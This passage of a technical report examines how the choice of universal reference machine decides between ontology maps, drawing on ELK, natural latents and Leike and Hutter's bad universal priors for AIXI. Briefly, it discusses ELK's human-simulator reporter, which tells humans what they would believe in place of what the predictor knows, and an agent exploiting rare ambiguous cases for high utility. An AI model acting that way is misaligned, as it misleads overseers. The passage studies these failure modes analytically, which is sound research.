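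Penalising computation looks more promising to them because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to make its own. They leave open whether a better dataset could preserve this advantage, which disappears if the training questions need only easy inferences. Rewarding varied answers works less well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a human would consider possible. This reporter gives varied answers without translating anything, and it is simpler than the translator whenever the simulator is much simpler than the translator.

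### When observations fix the translation

A length penalty is needed to choose between such maps because the observations don't distinguish them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which observations do determine a translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. In both models, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent's value is known, a property the paper calls mediation. Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy if its value can be worked out from either part alone. A natural latent has both properties. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions, since it can be worked out from either region and their microscopic details are otherwise nearly independent.

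If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob's latent must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and redundancy means that they have Alice's latent in common. Only natural latents have this guarantee. X₁ is itself a mediating latent, because once it is known, X₂ adds no information about it, and X₂ is one for the same reason. Bob could use either, so Alice's latent must be a function of both to be guaranteed to be a function of his.

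The sealed coin fails the redundancy condition because neither part of the world reveals which side is up. When the condition holds, the observations connect each value of Bob's latent to one value of Alice's, so there is no freedom to rename the values and no need to compare the lengths of rival maps.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error is the average number of bits needed to state Alice's latent given only one part of the world. The mediation error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the latent fully explains the connection between the parts. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

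One worked example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each. The two latents are the bias and the first batch's median, which is one bit. The mediation error is zero, and the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

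These errors are measured in bits, like the constants in the invariance theorem, but they depend on the probability distribution and not on a reference machine, so everyone who accepts the distribution gets the same number. More data can also reduce them. In the coin example, the uncertainty comes mainly from biases close to one half, and a hundred times as many flips would make that range about a tenth as wide.

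A patched map can still have a small average error. If a value of Bob's latent has a probability of one in a million, it can be completely ambiguous between two of Alice's values and add only a millionth of a bit to the error. That is negligible for prediction, but an agent may seek out the rare case if one reading gives it a high utility. The agent would then no longer encounter cases with the probabilities Wentworth and Lorell used to measure the error.

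Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one must be computable with certainty from either part of the world, and the two parts must be independent once it is known. The agents must also agree in their predictions, and the models of de Blanc's two corridors don't, because the old corridor takes three steps to cross and the new one takes four. The guarantee could therefore cover only parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly.

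*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extends the idea to agents that reason by shortest descriptions. It notes that description-length theory usually treats programs as black boxes and reveals little about the categories inside them. The machine-dependent constant returns with Kolmogorov complexity, because the chain rule for K holds only up to a constant. A guarantee that one latent can be computed from another with at most 300 extra bits is useful if the latent takes 10,000 bits to describe, but not if it is a single bit, such as the median of a batch of coin flips.

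## Reference machines built to reverse the choice, and bad universal priors

For any two maps, one can build a reference machine on which the longer map has the shorter program. The construction extends Müller's example for a single string in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*.

Müller takes an ordinary universal machine U and a string s of a million bits from coin tosses. U almost certainly has no short program for s, so the chance that it prints s when fed random bits is about 2^-1,000,000. He then defines a machine U_bad that prints s on input 0 and, on any input that starts with 1, drops the 1 and runs the rest as U would. U_bad is universal because it can run every program of U with one extra bit, and on random input it prints s with probability above one half.

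The theory of description length treats all universal machines alike, so it gives no reason to reject U_bad, however unnatural it looks. The invariance theorem holds for U and U_bad, with s playing the role of the built-in library in the earlier example. U_bad needs one extra bit to run U's programs, and U needs about a million extra bits to run U_bad's.

### Putting a list of maps in any order

For any finite list of maps between two world models, we can give each map a codeword from a prefix code and build a machine V that starts by reading the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, V reads a codeword and prints its map. If the bit is 1, V runs the rest of the program as U would. A map with a codeword of l bits then has a length on V that is one bit more than the smaller of l and its length on U. Every other map is exactly one bit longer on V than on U.

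The table applies this to the three maps used earlier to illustrate the invariance theorem, whose lengths on U are 1,000, 1,040 and 1,600 bits.

| Map | Length on U | Codeword | Length on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 110 | 4 |
| b | 1,040 | 10 | 3 |
| c | 1,600 | 0 | 2 |

On U, the prior odds favor a over c by 2^600 to one. On V, they favor c over a by four to one, and they would favor c by 2^399 to one if a had a codeword of 400 bits.

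The codewords have to be shorter than the maps' ordinary programs, because V can shorten a map's program as much as we like but can lengthen it by only one bit. If U prints some map with a 12-bit program, V can print it with 13 bits whatever codeword we assign, so another map will overtake it only if that map's codeword has fewer than 12 bits. This also limits how many maps V can reorder. If U needs 30 bits for every map on the list, V can put at most 30 of them in a strict order of our choosing, since a strict order of N maps takes codewords of N different lengths. To reorder a longer list, we can make V require k 1s instead of one in front of an ordinary program. The codewords can then be longer, but everything not on the list needs k extra bits.

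### What a reversal costs

By the invariance theorem, V can reverse the choice between two maps only if the two emulation lengths add up to at least the gap between the maps on U. Suppose V prints b when its program is the single bit 0. V needs one extra bit to run U's programs, so e(V,U) is 1. U can print b by running V's one-bit program through an interpreter, which takes e(U,V) + 1 bits in total. No program for b on U is shorter than K_U(b), so e(U,V) is at least K_U(b) − 1, and the two emulation lengths add up to at least K_U(b). This sum is always larger than the gap between a and b on U, which is K_U(b) − K_U(a). For map c, the sum is at least 1,600 bits and the gap is 600 bits.

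A machine can reverse a small gap by building in only part of a map. Suppose map a takes 1,000 bits on U and map b takes 1,040. Let V handle a program that starts with 0 by putting the first 60 bits of b's shortest program in front of the rest and running the result on U. If a program starts with 1, V runs the rest on U unchanged. Map b now takes 981 bits, and map a takes 1,001, provided that no program for a that begins with those 60 bits is shorter than 1,060 bits. U's interpreter for V has to contain the 60 bits and a short routine. If that comes to 90 bits, the two emulation lengths add up to 91, because V needs only 1 bit to emulate U. By the theorem, two machines whose sum is below 40 could not disagree about which map is shorter, so machines may need to differ by only a little more than the gap to reverse it.

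### Changing what an agent expects

Müller's machine changes the weight of a string. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, made the same kind of change to the prior of AIXI, the universal agent that maximises the number on its reward channel.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions and results. A policy is a rule that chooses an action after any such history. AIXI gives positive weight to every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, usually with more weight on those with shorter programs. The weighted sum of these environments is the universal mixture ξ, and AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected reward under ξ. Later rewards count for less, and Leike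 and Hutter scale the total so that a policy's value lies between 0 and 1.

Their main tool is a lemma about mixing. If ρ is any environment in the class, and q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 are rational numbers with q + q′ ≤ 1, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture. Multiplying every environment's weight by q and adding q′ to the weight of ρ gives this mixture. The new weights are still positive, computable from below, and add up to at most 1, which is all a universal prior requires. U_bad does the same for strings, with q = q′ = 1/2 and the string s in place of ρ. So a universal prior can put 99.9% of its weight on one environment of our choosing and share the remaining 0.1% among all the others.

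### A prior that makes every action equal

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The machine U′ reads an m-bit string from the front of its program and flips the agent's action at every step where the string has a 1. It then runs the rest of the program as U would, using the resulting actions.

Every program on U corresponds to 2^m equally weighted programs on U′, one for each m-bit string. For any m actions the agent takes, applying each of the strings to them produces every possible sequence of m actions exactly once. The total weight of any sequence of observations and rewards therefore doesn't depend on what the agent does. All policies have the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

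For m = 1, one possible environment gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. U′ gives the same weight to this environment and to a copy with the actions swapped, so each action has an expected reward of one half. For larger m, seeing which action was rewarded at the first step doesn't help at the second, because the string has a separate bit for each step.

Leike and Hutter call this choice of U′ unnatural because the shortest program on U′ has more than m bits. The choice also works only for the chosen m, since an agent with a longer lifetime on the same machine would have reason to prefer some actions after the first m steps.

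### A prior that punishes deviation

The *dogmatic prior* also works for an agent with an unlimited lifetime, and it can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Let π be a computable policy, such as doing nothing at every step. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent takes an action that π would not have taken, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. They choose a small number ε and form the mixture ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, which is universal by the mixing lemma.

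While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so their shares stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If ε is 0.01, these shares are about 99% and 1%. Deviating from π then has about a 99% chance of earning nothing ever again and about a 1% chance of earning at most the maximum of 1, so its value is at most 0.0099. Following π has the same value as it had under ξ. As long as that value stays above 0.01, following π is the only optimal action.

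The policy can be poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each bit predicted correctly, a policy that gets only every third bit right averages a reward of one third per bit. AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior follows that policy and does worse than random guessing. It avoids this only if it considers nothing beyond the next reward, because later punishments then don't affect its choice.

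Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reworks the proof so that it also covers classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. It pairs every environment with a twin that matches it while the agent follows π but punishes any deviation. The twin gets most of the original environment's weight, and an agent that follows π can't tell the two apart.

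### Scores that depend on the machine

These priors also affect a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its average value across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This average is the policy's value under ξ, which AIXI maximises by definition, so AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure and the agent use the same reference machine.

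Leike and Hutter show what happens when they use different ones:

- An AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score as close as we like to the minimum on the original measure. Some computable policy comes that close, because it can store the worst actions for the first k steps, after which discounting makes the remaining rewards almost worthless. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow that policy.
- We can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. Take the first action AIXI would choose, and define an environment where this action leads to reward 0 forever and any other leads to reward 1 forever. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε.
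- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the highest score on some version of the measure.

They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. Eleven years later, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defines AIXI's optimality relative to its prior. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though other agents get more reward in some environments.

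### How far the bad machines are from ordinary ones

Leike and Hutter also give upper bounds on the emulation lengths between U and each bad machine U′. The thesis adds a third prior, named after Kurt Gödel. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers.

| Prior | Extra bits for U to run U′ | Extra bits for U′ to run U |
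|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(PA) + O(1) | 0 |

If the agent's lifetime is long, the indifference prior needs a machine far from U, since a lifetime of a million steps makes one of the emulation lengths a million bits. The dogmatic prior doesn't need such a distant machine. U′ needs about seven extra bits to run U when ε is 0.01, and 20 when ε is one in a million. The number of bits U needs to run U′ depends on how hard it is to describe U, the policy and ε. A policy of always taking the same action takes few bits to describe, so K(U) may well be the largest term. Kolmogorov expected reasonable ways of programming to differ by hundreds of bits, and by that standard a machine that stops AIXI from ever exploring could be as close to U as an ordinary programming language is. A limit on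 emulation length would therefore have to be quite strict to exclude it.

Leike's *Gödel prior* is a problem for an agent that depends on proofs. AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI, runs only programs proven never to overstate their own value. The machine U′ runs each program as U does while also searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and it outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so U′ and U behave identically on every input. But verifying any program on U′ requires proving that the search never succeeds, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore has no verified programs to run. For maps, this means that two machines may assign the same length to every map and still differ in what an agent can prove about programs that run on them.

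### The same problem with two maps

Leike and Hutter's theorems don't apply directly to maps. Their priors range over environments that give rewards, and ξ and ν make different predictions about what would happen if the agent deviated from π. An experiment could show which is right, but the agent doesn't run it because, under its prior, it expects to lose too much reward. No experiment can decide between maps A and B, because they share the same new model and its predictions. In both cases the prior determines the choice and no evidence arrives that could change it, so any bias in the prior is permanent.

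The corridor can illustrate the harm from such a bias. Suppose the old goal gives utility 1 to old cell 3, 0.7 to the left end and 0 to the other two cells. In the old corridor the agent could be in cell 3 at most every other step, for an average utility of 0.5, so it did better by staying at the left end.

Under map A, only new cell 4 counts as old cell 3, so the agent still does best at the left end, where it gets 0.7 per step. Under map B, new cell 3 counts too, so the agent can get 1 on every step by walking between new cells 3 and 4.

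Suppose the agent averages the two maps' utilities, weighting each map by 2^-length, and let p be map B's share of the total weight. New cell 3 then has utility p, and walking between new cells 3 and 4 gives (1 + p)/2 per step. This is better than the left end if p is above 0.4.

| Reference machine | Share of B | Walking between new cells 3 and 4 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally long | 1/2 | 0.75 | Walk |
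| A one bit shorter | 1/3 | 0.67 | Left end |
| B has a one-bit program, A takes 30 bits | almost 1 | almost 1 | Walk |

One bit in favor of A is enough to permanently change what the agent does. An agent at the left end loses 0.3 on every step if its designer would have wanted B, and an agent that walks loses 0.2 if the designer would have wanted A. In both cases, the agent sees exactly what its new model predicts.

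### Are the machines too contrived to matter?

One can object that nobody would choose a machine with a million random bits built into it, and Leike and Hutter agree that their own bad machines should count as unnatural. They consider accepting only machines that U can emulate and that can emulate U, both with short interpreters, but point out that the choice of U is then as arbitrary as before.

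The objection is strong against large reversals but weaker against near-ties. A machine that puts map c ahead of map a has to contain about 600 bits that favor c, and it's reasonable to ask how they got there. But a small difference in how a language encodes tables could make A one bit shorter than B by accident. So contrived machines show that the theorem's threshold can't be made much lower, but they provide little evidence about how often ordinary machines disagree.

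Another reply is to average over all machines instead of choosing one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) puts a prior on universal machines and mixes their predictions. Young proves that if every universal machine has some weight, the average is the prior of a single universal machine, and that the prior of any universal machine can be written as such an average. Choosing the weights is therefore equivalent to choosing a machine. The proof generalises the mixing lemma.

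Young's scheme can learn from a collection of strings by multiplying each machine's weight by the probability that the machine gave to each string. This would count against U_bad, which reserves half its probability for s, so its weight halves relative to U's with nearly every string that isn't s. But if one machine has a one-bit program for map A, another has a one-bit program for map B, and both are otherwise the same as U, then both weights halve relative to U's with every string of ordinary data. The odds between the two machines therefore never change unless the data include the maps themselves.

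### Does it matter if prediction is safe?

Leike and Hutter accept that compression and prediction work with any universal machine. Predicting with U_bad instead of U adds one bit to the complexity of a sequence, which raises the error bound by at most one error. But the constant matters over a short run. Young describes the error bounds as "finite but arbitrarily large", and on a machine whose shortest program has more than m bits, the bound guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

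AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly, even with a dogmatic prior, but it doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. So there is no invariance theorem for AIXI's behaviour, although there is one for the description lengths that its prior is based on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and proves similar guarantees. If the true world is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth, and groups of such agents settle into a state where each one's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs. A dogmatic agent would meet that standard too, since following π is the best response to what it believes.

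None of this helps with maps A and B, which differ only in what they imply for the goal.

### Adding exploration

The most successful reply adds exploration to the agent. Laurent Orseau had shown that an agent which simply maximises expected reward under a universal prior fails in some computable environments, whatever the prior, because at some point it decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops looking for a better one. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore described in 2013, fixes this by spending periods purely on gathering information whenever it expects to learn enough. In the long run, its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero, whichever reference machine is used.

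Leike proved a similar result for Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior and ε at 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the part of the mixture that doesn't punish deviation. Eventually such a draw leads the agent to depart from π. Any reward above zero then refutes ν and removes the bias.

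Work since 2016 has strengthened these guarantees. Under Thompson sampling the expected shortfall goes to zero, but Leike gives an example where the agent still makes serious mistakes infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that the shortfall itself goes to zero with probability 1 for an agent that explores in proportion to what it expects to learn. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reviews the known agents of this kind and notes that this strong result requires geometric or similar discounting of rewards. Simpler methods, such as occasionally acting at random, work only in a much more restricted set of environments.

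An agent that is sure to find the best policy in every environment has to try everything, including actions that may lead into a trap it can't leave. Leike points out that an agent either falls into the trap or fails to meet this standard. If ν were the true environment, an exploring agent would end up with reward 0 forever. An agent's losses stay small relative to its lifetime only if its environment lets it recover from mistakes.

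Even an agent that could explore without risk would not learn which map is right. Suppose it applies Thompson sampling to A and B on the machine where A is one bit shorter. It draws A two thirds of the time and stands at the left end, and it draws B one third of the time and walks between new cells 3 and 4. No observation changes these odds, so it continues in the same proportions forever. Its average reward per step is 0.8 if B is right and 0.63 if A is right. BayesExp would not explore to choose between the maps, because it expects to gain no information about which is right.

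Exploration would start to work if the maps predicted different observations. For example, the agent might ask the designer whether new cell 3 counts as old cell 3 and get an answer. A and B would then be two hypotheses about that answer, and if the agent trusted it, a single question would settle the choice, whether the prior favored one map by one bit or by forty. This depends on the designer being able to judge the case. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the two reporters give the same answer to every question that the humans can check, so asking more questions of that kind would not change the prior odds between them.

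## Attempts to define a natural reference machine

A good reason to prefer one universal machine as the reference machine would settle the disagreement over maps A and B. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one non-arbitrarily. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) examines whether later suggestions have narrowed the choice.

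One suggestion is to require more of the reference machine U than that its program lengths match every other machine's up to a constant. Solomonoff's stronger condition is that for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any program, does what V does with that program alone. A machine that runs only programs with an even number of bits can meet the weaker condition but not Solomonoff's.

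The stronger condition excludes nothing that matters here, because any machine D that meets the weaker condition, with programs that need not be self-delimiting, can be modified to meet the stronger one without changing the length of any object's shortest program. A program that starts with a long enough row of zeros is never the shortest for any output, because the row can be described more briefly. D can therefore be changed to run whatever follows the zeros as a machine of Solomonoff's kind would. Bauwens and colleagues prove the same for machines with side information, such as two world models on the tape, and for self-delimiting programs without side information.

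They also point out that some universal machines give every object an even length and others give every object an odd one. On either kind, one map can never be exactly one bit shorter than another, so the one-bit gap that sent the corridor agent to the left end would not exist.

### Letting machines rank one another

Müller wanted a formal reason to reject U_bad, his universal machine with a million random bits built in. U_bad can emulate an ordinary machine U far more easily than U can emulate U_bad. He took this as a sign that unnatural machines are generally hard to emulate, and looked for a way to turn that difficulty into a probability for each machine.

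His method uses the fact that a machine that has read part of its input behaves like another machine from then on. Every machine has two successors, one for a first bit of 0 and one for a first bit of 1. If the machine is universal, at least one of its successors is universal too. This defines a random walk that moves at each step to a universal successor, chosen by a coin toss when both are universal.

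From U_bad, the walk moves to U at once, because the other successor can only print the built-in string. Returning to U_bad takes a path about a million bits long. After many steps, the walk should be at U much more often than at U_bad.

The long-run shares would be a stationary distribution, a set of weights that add up to 1 and that a further step of the walk leaves unchanged. In symbols, the weight μ has to satisfy

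μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P(V → U),

where the sum runs over all universal machines V and P(V → U) is the chance that the walk moves from V to U in one step. A machine would then rank highly if highly ranked machines often emulate it. Averaging a string's probability over all machines, with these weights, would give a probability that no longer depends on anyone's choice of machine.

### Why the walk never settles

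The walk can get from any universal machine to any other and has no fixed period, so either every machine has a positive long-run share or every share is zero. Müller proves that the shares are zero by constructing machines that the walk can follow forever.

His machine M₁ divides its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If it finds a block of all zeros, it runs the rest of the input as U would. Otherwise, it prints a 1 for each complete block.

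Let M₂ be the machine that M₁ becomes after reading a first block that is not all zeros, M₃ the machine it becomes after two such blocks, and so on. The blocks' exact contents don't matter, because M₁ uses only the fact that none of them was all zeros. Each of these machines is universal, since Mᵢ becomes U if its next i bits are zeros. They are all different, because with no input Mᵢ prints i − 1 ones.

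The walk moves from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ unless the next i bits are all zeros, so it does so with probability 1 − 2^-i. The chance that it follows the whole sequence without a break is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … = 0.2887…

The walk is still on the sequence with probability 0.328 after three blocks and 0.289 after ten. Once it reaches M₁₀, its chance of ever leaving the sequence is about 0.2%. The probability that the walk never returns to M₁ is therefore at least 0.2887. If the process had a stationary distribution, return would be certain, so it has none. Every long-run share is therefore zero, and the method gives U and U_bad the same rank.

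Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the sequence mostly emulates a slightly changed copy of itself. The proof shows that the original idea fails because a contrived machine, though hard for an ordinary machine to emulate, may be easy for other contrived machines to emulate, and there are infinitely many of those.

### Smaller sets of machines

The walk can settle into a stationary distribution if it stays within a smaller set of machines. In one example, Müller picks a short string u and a universal machine U, then alters every machine so that it restarts as U whenever u appears in its input. If u has two bits, the walk has at least one chance in four of restarting within two steps from any machine in the set. Because the walk keeps returning to the altered version of U, a stationary distribution exists, and that machine has at least a quarter of the total weight.

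The altered U gets a weight of one quarter because the designer chose to restart at U. A designer who chose a machine like U_bad, which has a string s built in, would have given that machine the quarter instead.

Within such a set, the weights do depend on emulation lengths. If C and D are two machines in the set, Müller shows that

2^-e(C,D) ≤ μ(D)/μ(C) ≤ 2^e(D,C).

The left side holds because a walk at C gets to D in e(C,D) steps with probability at least 2^-e(C,D). The right side follows by exchanging C and D. With the earlier illustrative figures of 300 and 200 bits, V's weight would lie between 2^-300 and 2^200 times U's, which is a very weak constraint. For U and U_bad, the bound limits U_bad to at most twice U's weight, so it doesn't ensure that a contrived machine ranks low.

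The smaller sets give each string a probability that doesn't depend on where the walk starts. Under some further conditions, this probability equals the weighted average over machines that Müller set out to define, but the set still has to be chosen.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second argument shows that a method based only on how machines emulate one another cannot identify even a natural set of machines.

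Now let σ be a computable permutation of strings instead of old states. Applying σ to everything a machine C prints gives another machine, σ∘C. If C becomes D after reading a bit, then σ∘C becomes σ∘D after reading the same bit. The renamed machines therefore emulate one another with the same probabilities as the originals at every step.

So if a set of machines has a stationary distribution, the set of renamed machines also has one, with the same weights. Suppose the first set gives the string for map A a probability of 0.02 and the string for map B a probability of 0.01. If σ swaps these two strings and leaves all others alone, the renamed set gives A 0.01 and B 0.02. Nothing in the emulation process distinguishes the two sets, so it gives no reason to call one more natural than the other.

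One could try to avoid this by using a set that contains the renamed version of each of its machines, so that a string and its renamed counterpart always have equal probability. For instance, if the set contains a bitwise inverse for every machine, 10111 and 01000 are equally likely. But if the set is closed under so many renamings that every string has the same probability as infinitely many others, no stationary distribution exists, because infinitely many equal probabilities can add up to at most 1 only if they are all zero. The set of all universal machines is closed under every computable renaming, which gives a second proof that the original method fails.

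Closure under a few renamings is still useful because it forces a tie when there is no reason to prefer either map. Leike and Hutter mention a similar idea by Shane Legg and Joel Veness for the intelligence measure, choosing a prior so symmetric that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. For world models, a set closed under swapping heads and tails would make the two maps for a sealed coin exactly equal in length. An agent would then know that length gives no guidance about the coin, instead of acting on an arbitrary feature of its programming language.

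### What the renaming means for maps

Müller interprets σ as a renaming of the objects that the strings describe. His example is a box of gas. To measure the complexity of its exact state, one has to write the state as a string, which can list the positions or the velocities first and use various number formats. If two such encodings are one-to-one and computable, a computable permutation turns one into the other. The complexity of the gas then depends on the encoding. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the constants from Kolmogorov complexity will face this ambiguity and must fail.

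The theorems cover only methods that rank machines by emulation, so the wider conclusion rests on argument rather than proof. They do not cover rankings by other features, such as how few states a Turing machine needs, though someone would still have to choose how to read the machine's tape.

For maps, the renaming could apply to either the states or the maps. The states are numbered arbitrarily, but conditioning on both models largely removes the effect of the numbering, because a program with the models on its tape can refer to a state by its role, for example as the cell where the agent sees the right end. A map that a program can define entirely by roles therefore has a description whose length doesn't depend on the numbering.

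Conditioning doesn't stop the renaming of whole maps. Let V be a machine that runs every program as U does, but reverses both corridors in any corridor map before printing it. It can find the ends of the corridors from the models on its tape. To make V do what some machine T does, we take U's interpreter for "T with its maps reversed", and V's own reversal cancels the other one. So V is universal too, and

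K_V(A | O₀, O₁) = K_U(B | O₀, O₁),

with the same equation for A and B exchanged. If A is g bits shorter than B on U, then B is g bits shorter than A on V. V has no long string hidden in it, only a short routine. It also does not help to call V the contrived one because of its extra step, since U is equally V with a reversal added.

Another way to deal with arbitrary labels is to measure each map under whichever numbering of the states makes it shortest. This defeats the purpose of a length penalty, because a table full of arbitrary exceptions can then have a short description. An arbitrary table from a million new states to 100 old ones normally needs about 6.6 million bits. If the new states are numbered so that those sent to old state 1 come first, then those sent to old state 2, and so on, the table can be described by how many new states go to each old state, which takes about 1,500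 bits. The rest of the information is in the numbering, which the measured length doesn't include.

Counting the bits needed to specify the numbering leads back to the original measure and its dependence on the machine. A program could renumber the models, compute the map and restore the original numbers, so the total can't be shorter than the ordinary conditional length by more than a constant. Using the numbering that makes a map longest would stop arbitrary tables from looking simple, but V would still exchange the lengths of A and B.

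### Short compilers in both directions

Marcus Hutter's proposal starts from a reference machine U and accepts another machine only if U has a short compiler for it. In this report, the emulation length is the length of such a compiler. Leike and Hutter add that one could also require a short compiler for U on the other machine. Both requirements are needed, because U_bad fails only the first, and the indifference prior's machine for an agent with a long lifetime can fail only the second.

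If L is the most bits the rule allows in either direction, any gap above 2L on U has the same sign on every accepted machine. With L at 100, map c, which is 600 bits longer than map a on U, is longer on all of them. Map b is only 40 bits longer than a on U, so L would have to be below 20 to settle that choice. Few machines would meet that limit, since even a small change to U can require U to run an interpreter for itself.

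Leike and Hutter object that the rule "just pushes the choice of the UTM [universal Turing machine] to the reference machine". In the earlier example, the emulation lengths between U and V are 300 and 200 bits. Suppose one designer starts from U, another starts from V, and both set L at 100. No machine can be acceptable to both, because U could then emulate V through it with at most 200 bits, and the emulation takes 300. The first designer may find map a shorter by 210 bits on U, while the second finds map b shorter by 210 bits on V. The invariance theorem allows this because the emulation lengths add up to 500 bits, more than the 420 that such a reversal requires. Each designer would find that all the machines they consider acceptable favor the same map, but the two designers would choose opposite maps.

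The rule is also unlikely to exclude the reversing machine described above. Its compilers contain an interpreter and a short reversing routine, so any L large enough to admit a variety of ordinary machines will probably admit it.

### A natural way of writing things down

Rathmanner and Hutter write that agreeing on a natural machine amounts to agreeing on a natural encoding scheme. They acknowledge that the core problem remains, though they suggest that agreeing on an encoding scheme may seem easier.

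The corridor shows why. Every map that keeps the cells in order and uses every old cell sends exactly one pair of neighbouring new cells to the same old cell, so the position of that pair specifies the map. For A the pair is new cells 2 and 3, and for B it is new cells 3 and 4. It seems natural to number the pairs in order and give the earlier ones shorter codewords, 0 for the first, 10 for the second and 110 for the third.

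| Counting from | Codeword for A | Codeword for B | Share of B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left end | 10 | 110 | 1/3 | Left end |
| The right end | 110 | 10 | 2/3 | Walk |

The last column uses the earlier goal, with utility 1 for old cell 3 and 0.7 for the left end, and an agent that averages over A and B. New cell 4 has utility 1 under both maps, but new cell 3 has utility 1 only under B, so walking between them gives about 0.67 per step in the first row and 0.83 in the second. Neither code is contrived, yet the agent's behaviour depends on which end its designer counted from. A code that uses two bits for every position makes A and B equally long, but choosing between the codes is again a matter of judgement.

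Textbooks choose a reference machine by convention. Bauwens and colleagues quote André Nies's definition of a standard machine, which counts the zeros before the first one in its input, then runs the rest of the program on the machine at that position in a list. This encoding is about as simple as possible, but the order of the list still favors some machines, because a machine's position determines how many bits it takes to emulate it.

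Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, they would still have to choose how to get a universal prior from it. Leike and Hutter describe two standard ways: give each hypothesis the weight 2^-K, or feed the machine random bits and see how often it produces each result. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter showed that the two are equivalent up to a constant factor but not necessarily equal. A constant factor in weight corresponds to a constant number of bits in length, which may be enough to change which map is shortest in a near-tie.

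### Treating the choice as prior knowledge

Solomonoff came to accept that predictions depend on the machine. He saw choosing a machine as a legitimate way to include what one already knows, like choosing a prior in any other Bayesian method. Someone who knows physics can use a machine with short programs for physical laws and will get better predictions early on.

Rathmanner and Hutter propose two ways to add knowledge without altering the machine. The first measures the complexity of each hypothesis given the knowledge y, as K(ν | y). No hypothesis loses weight by more than a constant factor, because a program can ignore y. The second places y in front of the data, as if the predictor had already observed it. They argue that the machine matters only for short sequences, and that no sequence is short any more if y contains all scientific knowledge, so the choice of machine has little effect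 on the predictions.

This works for prediction because y provides a long test of the machine's bias, but there is no such test for the length of a map. As with conditioning on the two models, putting extra information on the tape shortens the map but not the emulation lengths, so the choice of machine can matter more than it would without that information.

The choice of machine would matter less if y contained many examples of translations. Scientists have often carried a concept from one theory to the next, as when they identified the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules. With a long record of such cases, choosing a map means predicting the next entry, and the usual guarantees apply. If a machine gave a bad pattern of translation a head start of 40 bits, forty entries that each doubled the odds in favor of a better pattern would cancel it. This is probably the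 most useful version of the idea for maps, but it requires a record of similar cases, and the history of physics has none that would settle what to call the middle cell of a lengthened corridor.

Solomonoff's view also fits maps less well than it fits prediction. If a designer builds in the laws of physics, observation can confirm or refute that knowledge. But by building in a shorter program for A than for B, the designer decides what "old cell 3" should mean in the new corridor. That may be a good decision, but the designer has then chosen the map and could state it directly without counting bits.

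### Keeping only what every machine agrees on

The remaining option is to leave the choice of machine open. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) does this in a theory of physics that starts from what an observer sees instead of from an external world. In this theory, a universal prior gives the probabilities of the observer's next observation, and nature doesn't determine which universal prior. One may pick any machine but must then keep it, and only predictions that are the same for every machine count as predictions of the theory.

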